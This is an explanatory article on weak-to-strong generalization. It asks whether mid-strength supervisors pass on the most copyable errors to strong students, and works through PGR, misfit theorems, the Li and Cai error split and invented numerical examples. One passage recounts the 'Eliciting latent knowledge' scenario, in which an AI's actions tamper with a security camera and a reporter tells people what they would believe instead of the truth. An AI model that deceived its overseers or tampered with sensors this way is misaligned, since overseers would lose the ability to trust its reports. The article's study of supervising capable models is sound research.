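# Whether mid-strength supervisors produce the errors strong students most readily imitate

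## The claim about mid-strength supervisors and the experiment behind it

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns a task from a less capable model's answers and ends up better at the task than that model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, named the effect and introduced the experiment that most later work follows. The less capable model is the weak supervisor, its answers are the weak labels, and the model that learns from them is the strong student. The student usually outperforms its supervisor, but it also picks up some of the supervisor's mistakes.

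The mid-strength hypothesis is a guess that this copying is worst when the supervisor is neither very weak nor very strong. A very weak supervisor answers almost at random, and random errors give a student little to learn. A very strong supervisor makes few errors. A supervisor in between may rely on a shortcut that works often enough to persist through training but fails on a predictable class of cases, and a stronger model can learn that shortcut from the labels. If that is right, replacing a poor supervisor with a mediocre one could make things worse. Each step of this argument is an assumption. For instance, a supervisor that scores barely above chance might be following a crude rule rather than guessing.

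### The experiment

Burns and colleagues wanted to study people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers now steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the kind of output they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. But they could not reliably judge whether a million lines of complicated code from a superhuman assistant did what the user asked or were safe to run. No such assistant existed to experiment on, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

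1. Make the supervisor. The experimenters take a small pretrained model and fine-tune it (continue its training on one specific task) with true labels. The supervisor then predicts answers for examples it has not seen, and these predictions are the weak labels.
2. Train the student. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels alone.
3. Train the ceiling. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, to find out how well it can do the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

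For the main tests, the team turned 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions, balanced so that guessing scores 50%. They trained the supervisor on half of each dataset and had it label the other half with probabilities. They ran the same procedure on chess puzzles and on the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer. All supervisors and students came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of that family, not GPT-2 itself.

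One reason to expect the student to do better than its labels is that a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether a piece of code follows the instructions. The supervisor's labels then only need to show the student which of its existing abilities to use. There is an equally good reason to expect failure, since training pushes the student to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones.

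Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment differs from human supervision. First, their students had pretrained on human text that probably contained questions much like the test questions, which may have made good answers unusually easy to draw out. Second, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from so much human writing, whereas the students had no comparable practice at predicting what a small language model says. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a smaller problem in the experiment than it would be with human supervisors.

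### Performance gap recovered

To score a student, Burns and colleagues compare it with both its supervisor and its ceiling. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where each term is a test score such as accuracy. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

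In one of the paper's side experiments, on image recognition, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a linear classifier on top of a much better vision model that had learned from unlabelled images. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so it gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. The team repeated this with a less capable vision model, and that student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with true labels. Its PGR was higher, at about 58%, even though it was less accurate, because its lower ceiling left a smaller gap to close.

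PGR also depends on the performance measure and the training method. The research group EleutherAI computes it from ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, while Burns and colleagues mostly use accuracy. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with four billion on judging chat replies. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of AI agents then found a method that reached 0.97 with the same two models. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Anthropic's production training, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. A PGR therefore describes a supervisor, a student and a training method together, and a low PGR for a mid-strength supervisor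 under one method might well disappear under another.

### Noise-like and systematic errors

Suppose a trainee learns to grade essays by studying a thousand that a senior teacher has already marked. Occasionally the teacher writes a 6 instead of a 9 by mistake. Nothing about the essay predicts these noise-like errors, so they average out over the thousand essays. The teacher also takes off a point whenever the handwriting is untidy. This is a systematic error because it follows a rule, and a trainee who fits the teacher's marks closely will learn to penalise untidy handwriting too.

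If the trainee had only typed copies of the essays, the handwriting penalty would look like more random scatter, because nothing on the page would predict it. The same mistake can therefore be systematic for one student and noise-like for another, and Burns and colleagues also insist on considering a supervisor's errors in relation to the particular student. In the usual theoretical account, a student adopts the part of the error that it can represent and filters out much of the rest. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a small mathematical example for students that learn linearly. The supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest component of the supervisors' error lies inside or outside what the student can represent.

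### Three versions of the hypothesis

"Copying is worst in the middle" can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different measurement.

- The copied share peaks in the middle. Of the questions the supervisor gets wrong, the student repeats the mistake on a larger fraction when the supervisor is of middling strength.
- PGR dips in the middle. The student closes less of the gap to its ceiling under a middling supervisor than under a weaker or a stronger one.
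- A better supervisor gives a worse student. Somewhere along the scale, improving the supervisor lowers the student's own accuracy.

An invented example shows how these can differ. On a test of 100 questions, three supervisors get 40, 25 and 10 wrong, and the ceiling gets 8 wrong. Each student makes 6 mistakes on questions its supervisor got right, plus the mistakes it copies.

| Copied share under the weak, middling and strong supervisor | Student's mistakes | PGR | What holds |
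|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 18, 16, 9 | 0.69, 0.53, 0.50 | Only the copied share peaks in the middle |
| 30%, 40%, 20% | 18, 16, 8 | 0.69, 0.53, 1.00 | Copied share peaks and PGR dips, but the student keeps improving |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 14, 21, 8 | 0.81, 0.24, 1.00 | All three |
| 20%, 40%, 60% | 14, 16, 12 | 0.81, 0.53, −1.00 | Only the student's accuracy suffers in the middle |

In the top row, the student copies the largest share of errors from the mid-strength supervisor, but it still ends up better than the weak supervisor's student because the mid-strength supervisor makes fewer errors. More oddly, in the bottom row the copied share keeps rising as the supervisor gets stronger, yet the student is worst in the middle, because the strongest supervisor makes few errors to copy.

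Only the claim about the student's accuracy would give someone a reason to deliberately pick a weaker supervisor, and it is also the most demanding of the three. Li and Cai's example shows that it is possible in principle. If two equally accurate supervisors can yield students whose error differs by a factor of two, then a slightly more accurate supervisor with the wrong kind of error can yield a worse student. The example does not show whether real models' errors change in this way as the models grow and become more accurate.

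PGR is noisy for a near-peer supervisor, one almost as capable as the student, because the denominator is tiny. In the table, the strongest supervisor and the ceiling are two mistakes apart, so one more mistake by the student lowers PGR by 0.5. A dip or jump there may be little more than chance.

### Where the idea comes from

Burns and colleagues worry that if the weak labels contain systematic errors that are easy to learn, the student may learn to predict the supervisor's answer instead of answering the question. They also found signs of this. Student-supervisor agreement, the fraction of test questions on which the two give the same answer, was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student copies some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student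 must give the same wrong answer as the supervisor on at least 10% of the questions.

Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, since larger models have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get. They hypothesized from this that the outcome depends heavily on the structure of the supervisor's errors and on how easily the student can imitate them. In an appendix they conjecture that if two strong models do a task equally well but one is much better at imitating the weak labels, the better imitator will generalize worse, at least under plain fine-tuning. The mid-strength hypothesis borrows the idea of ease of imitation and adds a claim about how it changes with the supervisor's strength, which Burns and colleagues do not make. On their language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the supervisor.

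Their worry builds on an older one, which they cite. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors. The AI chooses its actions by predicting what the security camera will show. Some actions might tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine after the diamond has gone. An accurate prediction of that picture must account for the tampering, so the information that something is wrong exists inside the predictor. The question is how to train an add-on, called the reporter, to answer honestly about it.

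The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell what happened and label the answers. Two quite different reporters would pass that training because they give identical answers on the easy cases. The intended one, the direct translator, reads the state of the room from the predictor's internal computation and reports it in human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two reporters differ on the hard cases, where the video misleads the person and the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

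If the people who label the easy cases make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces those mistakes, and training will favour it. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this case aside, since for them the problem is bad enough when the labels are perfect, but it is the case that matters for the mid-strength hypothesis. A human simulator is the extreme form of a copying student. It can learn the supervisor's entire way of judging as a rule, so it can copy every patterned error, though not pen slips, which no model of the labeller could predict. But the argument applies just as much to excellent labellers as to middling ones, because excellent labellers' rare mistakes may also follow a pattern, and if anything that counts against a peak at mid-strength.

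No published paper seems to state the mid-strength hypothesis as a result, in any of its three versions, so it is best treated as a conjecture assembled from these parts. In the nearest published work, Li and Cai show that supervisors of equal accuracy can differ in value, but do not rank them by strength. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) does find an effect in the middle of a range, but the range is the number of weakly labelled examples, and the middle gives the best results. The simulations in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) do vary how informative the supervisor is, from almost uncorrelated with the truth to almost perfectly correlated, and the student's error falls steadily across that range.

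## Why a student copies the errors it can represent

The trainee who saw only typed essays could not learn the rule behind the teacher's handwriting penalty. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, formalized this kind of observation in a theorem about models that predict numbers. Under their assumptions, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the student's remaining error on the supervisor's labels.

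### The misfit theorem

The student in the theorem is a large pretrained model that turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. Training keeps the features frozen and adjusts only how the student computes a prediction from them, for example as a weighted sum. The set of functions the student can represent this way is its function class.

Write $f$ for the true answers, $g$ for the supervisor's answers, and $s$ for the student's answers after training on $g$. The distance between any two of these is their mean squared difference over the inputs:

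$$d(a,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(a(x)-b(x))^2\big]$$

The supervisor's error is then $d(g,f)$ and the student's error is $d(s,f)$. The distance $d(s,g)$ between the trained student and the labels it learned from is the misfit. The theorem is

$$d(s,f) \;\le\; d(g,f) - d(s,g)$$

The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's, so the theorem makes the gain at least as large as the misfit.

Suppose the teacher takes one point off for untidy handwriting, and half of the essays are untidy. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.5. A trainee who sees only typed copies could learn the true marks perfectly from correct labels, but cannot tell which essays were untidy. The trainee therefore fits the teacher's marks best by taking half a point off every essay. Each of its marks is then half a point from both the teacher's mark and the true mark, so its misfit to the teacher and its own error are both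 0.25. Its error is 0.25 lower than the teacher's, a gain equal to the misfit. The trainee still copies the average penalty, because it can learn that without seeing the handwriting.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The error is squared error, so the task is to predict a number.
- The function class is convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. All weighted sums of fixed features form a convex class.
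- The target is in the class, so the student could be perfect if it had perfect labels.
- The student finds the best fit to the weak labels over the whole distribution of inputs, which amounts to having unlimited data.

The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, whose answers can be any function of the input.

### Why it is true

Each function can be represented as a point in space, where $d$ is the squared distance between two points. The student's class is a convex region that contains the target but not the supervisor. Training moves the student to the point in that region nearest to the supervisor.

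From that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the target must be at least 90 degrees apart. If the angle were smaller, a short step towards the target would stay inside the region and bring the student closer to the supervisor, but the student is already as close as it can get. In a triangle with an angle of 90 degrees or more, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. Here, the opposite side runs from the supervisor to the target, and the other two sides are the misfit and the student's error.

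The algebra follows the same route.

1. Since $f - g = (f-s) + (s-g)$, squaring and averaging gives $d(g,f) = d(s,f) + d(s,g) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-g)]$. The theorem holds if the last term is not negative.
2. Move the student a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the target, to $s_\lambda = s + \lambda(f-s)$. Both $s$ and $f$ are in the class, so by convexity $s_\lambda$ is too.
3. No function in the class is nearer to $g$ than $s$ is, so $d(s_\lambda,g) \ge d(s,g)$. Expanding the left side gives $2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-g)] + \lambda^2 d(s,f) \ge 0$.
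4. Divide by $\lambda$ and let it shrink to zero. What remains is $\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-g)] \ge 0$, which is what step 1 needed.

If the class consists of all weighted sums of fixed features, the region is flat, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and the gain equals the misfit. Charikar and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial tasks, with a two-layer network supervising an eight-layer one, and the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The gain also tracked the misfit closely when the models predicted properties of molecules, and more loosely when they scored school essays and French reviews of public services.

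### When the student can express the supervisor

If the student's class contains the supervisor's function, that function is the closest fit to the supervisor. The student reproduces it exactly, so the misfit and the gain are both zero. A trainee with the handwritten originals, for example, learns to take a point off for untidiness and ends up with the teacher's error of 0.5.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example in which the supervisor is a crude rule for labelling film reviews. The rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. A bag-of-words student, which adds up a learned weight for each word in the review, can fit these labels perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero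 on everything else. It then copies every mistake in the labels and is useless on reviews that contain neither word. The misfit theorem does not strictly apply to yes-or-no labels, but the student fails to improve for the same reason.

The theorem predicts no gain in such a case, but misfit cannot be negative, so a student that meets the four assumptions is never worse than its own supervisor. If mid-strength supervisors made only errors that their students could represent, PGR would fall to zero in the middle of the range, but no lower. However, the theorem compares each student only with its own supervisor, so it does not show whether a better supervisor can produce a worse student than a poorer one does.

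### The exact split for a linear student

Li and Cai give an exact formula for students whose class is flat, and they drop the assumption that the target is in the class. Write the supervisor's answers as $g = f + e$, where $e$ is its error. Any function splits into a part inside the student's class and a part at right angles to the class, which no function in the class helps to predict. Training on squared error extracts the inside part of whatever the labels are. The labels here are $f + e$, so the student learns the inside part of the truth plus the inside part of the error:

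$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

$$\text{student's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + A$$

$$\text{gain} = \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 - A$$

The double bars stand for mean squared size. $A$ is the error the student would still have after training on true labels, because part of the target lies outside its class. If the target is in the class, $A$ is zero and the gain is the size of the error that the student cannot represent.

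For squared error, the copied share is $\varphi = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 / \|e\|^2$, the fraction of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. With typed essays, the student can represent the average penalty but not the variation around it. Each makes up half of the teacher's error, so $\varphi$ is one half. With handwritten originals, the student can represent both, so $\varphi$ is one.

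Li and Cai's example, in which supervisors with an average error of 5 produce a student error of either 3 or 6, applies these formulas. The student's floor is 2. One supervisor has an error of 8 and the other an error of 2, and each error lies either wholly inside or wholly outside the student's class.

| Situation | Supervisor's error | Inside the class | Outside the class | Student's error | Gain |
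|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger error outside | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| | average 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Larger error inside | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| | average 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | −1 |

In the first situation, the supervisor with an error of 8 produces a student with an error of 2, while the much better supervisor produces one with an error of 4. This is a small example of the most demanding version of the mid-strength hypothesis, and Li and Cai chose its error directions by hand.

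The negative gains in the table do not contradict Charikar and colleagues' theorem, since the target is outside the class. The gain is negative, meaning the student does worse than its supervisor, only when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is smaller than $A$. This happens when the supervisor comes closer to the truth than the student can on the part of the task that the student cannot express. A supervisor that answered zero on that part would produce a gain of zero.

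Charikar and colleagues produced such a reversal by having the eight-layer network supervise the two-layer one. Misfit then measured how much the student lost, and the plots mirrored the originals. They got a similar reversal without swapping the roles by having both networks learn their features from five tasks of 250 examples instead of ten tasks of 2,000. With less data, the smaller network learned the better features. Model size is therefore an unreliable guide to which model is stronger, particularly when the supervisor is a near peer of the student.

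Even when a student can represent the target, it can end up worse than its supervisor if training doesn't reach the best fit to the labels. Li and Cai give an example in which the true answer is 1 and the training method halves whatever the student learns. If the supervisor correctly answers 1, the student answers one half and has a squared error of 0.25. If the supervisor wrongly answers 2, its own squared error is 1, but the student answers 1 and has no error. Penalties on large weights and early stopping both shrink a student's answers in roughly this way, though rarely by the same factor throughout. The formulas above hold in general only for a student that fully fits the part of the labels inside its class. For other linear students, the error has an extra term that depends on how the supervisor's error aligns with the student's own bias.

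### Cross-entropy

Most weak-to-strong experiments use yes-or-no questions and train on cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model gives less probability to the labelled answer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to this case. The original proof used squared distance only because it obeys the rule about obtuse triangles. Bregman divergences, a family of measures, obey a version of the same rule.

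A Bregman divergence starts from a curve that bends upwards and measures how far the curve at one point lies above the tangent drawn at another. For the curve $x^2$, that height is $x^2 - y^2 - 2y(x-y) = (x-y)^2$, the squared distance. A different curve gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability forecasts are. Cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus a quantity that does not depend on the model. For a convex class that contains the target, this leads to

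$$\text{CE}(f,s) \;\le\; \text{CE}(f,g) - \text{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$$

Here CE is the average cross-entropy measured against the truth, and the KL term is the misfit. If the supervisor is in the student's class, the student again matches the supervisor exactly, so the misfit is zero.

The theorem assumes the student minimises $\text{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$, but ordinary training on weak labels minimises $\text{KL}(g\,\|\,s)$, so the guarantee does not cover it, even when only the last layer changes. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 99% and the student gives it 50%, $\text{KL}(g\,\|\,s)$ is 0.64 and $\text{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$ is 1.61. The theorem's objective therefore penalises a student much more for hedging where its supervisor is confident.

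Convexity is a further problem because an ordinary classifier passes a weighted sum of features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and the average of two such classifiers is generally not another one. Mulgund and Pabbaraju work around this by training a blend of $k$ classifiers, which adds an error term of order $\sqrt{c/k}$ for a task with $c$ categories. With $k = 100$, as in most of their experiments, $\sqrt{c/k}$ is about 3 on ImageNet, an image dataset with 1,000 categories. ImageNet was also the only dataset on which adding classifiers did not steadily close the gap between misfit and gain.

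On four language datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model as the supervisor, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss, as the theorem would suggest. But the misfit consistently exceeded the gain, whereas the theorem allows it to do so by at most the error term. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attributed much of this excess to targets outside the student's class, because even students trained on true labels kept a noticeable loss. When they scored the models against the predictions of the best strong model instead of the true labels, misfit and gain matched much more closely.

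The formulas for linear students may explain why the discrepancy goes in this direction. Misfit is the size of everything in the labels that the student cannot represent, including part of the truth. If that part of the truth is unrelated to the supervisor's error, the misfit is $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 + A$, while the gain is $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 - A$. Misfit then overstates the gain by twice the floor. A large misfit is a good sign only when the floor is small, and checking that requires some clean labels.

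The theorem also concerns loss, so it guarantees nothing about the number of wrong answers. A student can lower its loss by giving the same wrong answers with less confidence, which leaves its copied share, counted in questions, unchanged.

### Mistakes that conflict with their neighbours

Lang and colleagues work with yes-or-no labels directly and explain differently why a student drops some mistakes. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a review but correctly labels several paraphrases of it. A student that treats paraphrases alike cannot copy the wrong label without also getting the paraphrases wrong, so it fits its training labels better overall by disagreeing with the supervisor about the mislabelled review.

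Two properties have to hold for this to work. The student must be robust, meaning that it gives most inputs the same answer as their neighbours. And the correctly labelled inputs must have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones, a property that Lang and colleagues call expansion and measure by a number $c$. Suppose the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews and $c$ is 0.85. Then more than 76% of the mislabelled reviews must have a paraphrase among those 90%. Among the inputs with a given true label, and subject to some side conditions, the bound is

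$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; D + \alpha\Big(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\Big) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r$$

where $D$ is the rate at which the student disagrees with the weak labels, $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate, and $r$ is the fraction of inputs on which the student is not robust. Without any assumption about neighbours, all that follows is that the student's error is at most $D + \alpha$.

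To test this, they kept the two-word rule as the supervisor and trained a linear classifier on the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents sentences by their meaning. The rule's mistakes depended on whether particular words appeared, while the student's features mostly reflected the review's meaning. The error rates below are the worst of five training runs, measured on reviews that the rule had labelled.

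| Reviews | Measured $c$ | Supervisor's error | Disagreement with weak labels | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

(The bounds come from a sharper version of the theorem.) The student made fewer errors than the supervisor on negative reviews and slightly more on positive ones, where the measured expansion was also lower. If the figures in each row came from the same run, the student fixed about 9.5 of the supervisor's 11 points of error on negative reviews and added 2.5 of its own. On positive reviews, it fixed about 13.5 of the 33 points and added 15.5. By that estimate, it copied about one in seven of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews and three in five on positive ones.

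With squared error, as in Charikar and colleagues' setting, any failure to fit the labels moves the student towards the truth. This did not hold for the positive reviews here. The student disagreed with its supervisor on 29% of them and gained nothing, because more than half of the disagreements were about reviews the supervisor had got right.

This is weak evidence for the general account because it comes from one dataset, one rule and one student. Measuring expansion exactly is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues estimated it by retraining the student on many samples and taking the lowest value they found, which can miss lower values.

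### Finite data and full fine-tuning

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for $n$ weakly labelled examples and a target at distance $\varepsilon$ from the nearest function in the class. The inequality survives with three extra terms, of order

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \Big(\frac{C}{n}\Big)^{1/4}, \qquad \Big(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ grows with the complexity of the class and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. These terms shrink slowly. Because of the fourth root, cutting the last two by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as much data. And a target that misses the class by only 0.01 loosens the bound by something of the order of 0.1. For a near-peer supervisor, whose student has little left to gain, slack of that size can easily swamp the whole effect.

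The slack also shows up in real data. On ESOL, a dataset on how well molecules dissolve in water, the error of the supervisor with the widest layers minus the misfit was −0.89. Without the extra terms, this difference would be an upper limit on the student's squared error, which cannot be negative. The student's error was 1.39.

Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight of the student, is a more serious gap because the functions a neural network can reach do not form a convex class. Charikar and colleagues tested a mild departure from convexity by adding a curved function after the student's last layer. The gain still matched the misfit for all three functions they tried. This is encouraging, but retraining a whole language model is a much bigger change.

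Taken literally, the theory would also predict the wrong result for full fine-tuning. Enlarging the class of functions a student can represent can only bring it closer to the labels. A large network can compute more or less anything a small one can, so with unlimited data it should reproduce its supervisor and gain nothing. Burns and colleagues instead found that students usually beat their supervisors and that larger students copied fewer errors. In practice, the relevant class is presumably the set of functions that limited training reaches from the pretrained starting point, and none of these theorems describes that set.

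The results for Mulgund and Pabbaraju's larger GPT-2 students are easier to reconcile with the theory. Each student had its own frozen features, so a larger student could not represent every function a smaller one could, and misfit could increase with student size.

### Supervisor strength is missing from the theorems

The misfit theorem never uses the fact that the supervisor is weak. Neither do Li and Cai's formulas, which represent the supervisor only as an error with a part inside the student's class and a part outside it. A supervisor's strength affects the total size of that error, but the formulas don't restrict how $\varphi$ changes as the total shrinks. The copied share could therefore peak at medium strength, or rise or fall across the whole range.

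Lang and colleagues' bound depends on the supervisor's error rate $\alpha$, which must be below 50% for each true label. The factor $2\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$ in the bound is 0.28 at an error rate of 11%, 1.9 at 33% and 9 at 45%. The guarantee therefore weakens steadily as the supervisor gets closer to guessing, and mid-strength supervisors are not a special case. A weak guarantee does not mean that the student copies more, only that the theorem cannot rule copying out.

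The theory also doesn't support the assumption that very weak supervisors make random errors. Lang and colleagues point out that labeling data with a weak model or rule involves no separate source of noise, because the model or rule alone determines each input's label. A rule that looks for two words is among the crudest supervisors, yet a bag-of-words student can copy its errors perfectly.

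## When a better supervisor would give a worse student

Any danger from mid-strength supervisors must come from how the copied share changes as the supervisor's error shrinks, which the theorems don't determine. A few lines of algebra, starting from Li and Cai's formula, give a condition that an experiment could test. Li and Cai do not state this condition, and no other published paper appears to. The supervisors in the examples are invented.

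### The condition

Let $E$ be the supervisor's mean squared error and $\varphi$ the copied share. Suppose that the target lies in the student's class and that the student fits its labels as well as the class allows. The student then keeps the representable part of the error and loses the rest:

$$\text{student's error} = \varphi E$$

The ceiling makes no error, because the student's class contains the target. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is therefore the whole of $E$, and the student closes $E - \varphi E$ of it. With squared error as the performance measure,

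$$\text{PGR} = \frac{E - \varphi E}{E} = 1 - \varphi$$

PGR thus depends only on the kind of error the supervisor makes, while the student's own error also depends on the amount.

Now compare supervisor 1 with a better supervisor 2, so that $E_2 < E_1$. The better supervisor gives the worse student exactly when $\varphi_2 E_2 > \varphi_1 E_1$, or

$$\frac{\varphi_2}{\varphi_1} > \frac{E_1}{E_2}$$

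A better supervisor gives a worse student only if the share of its errors that the student copies grows by a larger factor than the supervisor's error shrinks. If supervisor 2 makes half as much error as supervisor 1, the copied share must more than double. If it makes 10% less error, the copied share must rise by more than a ninth.

Since $\varphi$ cannot exceed 1, some upgrades are safe whatever the new supervisor's mistakes look like. If a student copies 70% of its current supervisor's error, a replacement with at least 30% less error cannot make the student worse, even if the student copies all of the new supervisor's error. The risk is greatest when the current supervisor's errors are mostly noise-like, because then almost any patterned error is worse for the student.

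The mathematics allows $\varphi$ to change this quickly. Li and Cai prove that supervisors with the same error can produce students with any error from the floor up to the floor plus the supervisor's entire error, provided there are enough directions inside and outside the student's class. They also simulated supervisors and ranked them by accuracy and by value to the student. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70 when the errors pointed evenly in all directions and 0.34 when the errors had structure. They constructed these supervisors themselves and leave open whether real ones behave the same way.

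### Three cases

Suppose a weak, a middling and a strong supervisor have errors of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. The middling supervisor gives a worse student than the weak one only if the share of its errors that the student copies is more than 1.6 times as large. The strong supervisor gives a worse student than the middling one only if that share is more than 2.5 times as large.

| Copied share under the weak, middling and strong supervisor | Student's error | PGR | Versions of the hypothesis that hold |
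|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.04, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | All three |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.20, 0.175, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | Copied share peaks and PGR dips |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | None |

In the top row, the copied share grows eightfold from the weak supervisor to the middling one, and the student's error grows fivefold. This is a danger zone, a range of strengths in which improving the supervisor harms the student. The strong supervisor has a quarter of the weak one's error but still produces a marginally worse student.

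In the middle row, the copied share grows by a factor of only 1.4, so the middling supervisor's student is better than the weak supervisor's despite the dip in PGR.

In the bottom row, as the supervisor improves, it makes fewer errors but the student copies a larger share of them. PGR falls steadily, yet every improvement in the supervisor still helps the student. Real models may be closer to this pattern, since Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

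As in the earlier example of 100 questions, a steep enough rise in the copied share at the weak end is enough to create a danger zone, even if the share never peaks. From the weakest supervisor to the strongest, copied shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 give student errors of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.09.

These cases assume that the student could be perfect with perfect labels. If part of the target lies outside the student's class, the student's error is $A + \varphi E$, where $A$ is the floor. The condition for a worse student stays the same, because the floor adds equally to both students' errors. PGR does change:

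$$\text{PGR} = 1 - \frac{\varphi E}{E - A}$$

With a floor of 0.05, the PGRs in the middle row become 0.43, 0.13 and 0. The dip disappears and PGR declines steadily, even though the copied share still peaks in the middle. PGR therefore falls for a near-peer supervisor partly because it is close to the ceiling, and this can hide a peak in copying. Experimenters looking for a danger zone should compare the students' errors directly.

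### Rule-based error must rise before it falls

The product $\varphi E$ is the total amount of error that follows rules the student can represent. The demanding version of the hypothesis requires this total to rise before it falls as supervisors improve.

Because the supervisor's overall error falls at every step, any rise in its rule-based error must come with a larger fall in its noise-like error. In the top row of the table, moving from the weak supervisor to the middling one removes 0.31 of noise-like error (from 0.36 to 0.05), which the student would have filtered out anyway, and adds 0.16 of rule-based error (from 0.04 to 0.20), which the student copies. In the middle row, rule-based error goes from 0.20 to 0.175 to 0.05 and noise-like error from 0.20 to 0.075 to 0.05. Both fall at every step, so no upgrade makes the student worse.

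Suppose a new teacher marks essays erratically. With practice, the teacher notices that long essays tend to be good and starts to mark by length. The marks become more accurate on average, but a trainee who learns from them now picks up a preference for long essays. With more experience, the teacher learns to judge the argument, and the preference fades. The risk of passing on this error would therefore be highest at the middle stage.

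A new shortcut doesn't necessarily raise the total, though. If the new teacher had at first favoured essays on familiar topics, then dropped that habit when it learned to favour long ones, one rule would have replaced another and the total might not have risen. The total also depends on which rules the trainee can represent, so the same sequence of teachers could be dangerous for one trainee and harmless for another.

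### When a weak supervisor errs at random

The mid-strength hypothesis assumes that very weak supervisors make mostly noise-like errors. In the simplest case, the task is yes-or-no, with true answers split equally between +1 and −1, and the supervisor flips 45% of its labels at random.

1. A flipped label is 2 away from the truth, so its squared error is 4. The supervisor's mean squared error is $0.45 \times 4 = 1.8$.
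2. The best fit to the labels is their average for each kind of question. If the truth is +1, that average is $0.55 - 0.45 = 0.1$. The student therefore predicts one tenth of the truth everywhere.
3. The student is 0.9 away from the truth on every question, so its squared error is 0.81.
4. The student is 0.9 away from the labels that are right and 1.1 away from those that are wrong. The misfit is $0.55 \times 0.81 + 0.45 \times 1.21 = 0.99$.

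The misfit theorem holds exactly, since $1.8 - 0.99 = 0.81$.

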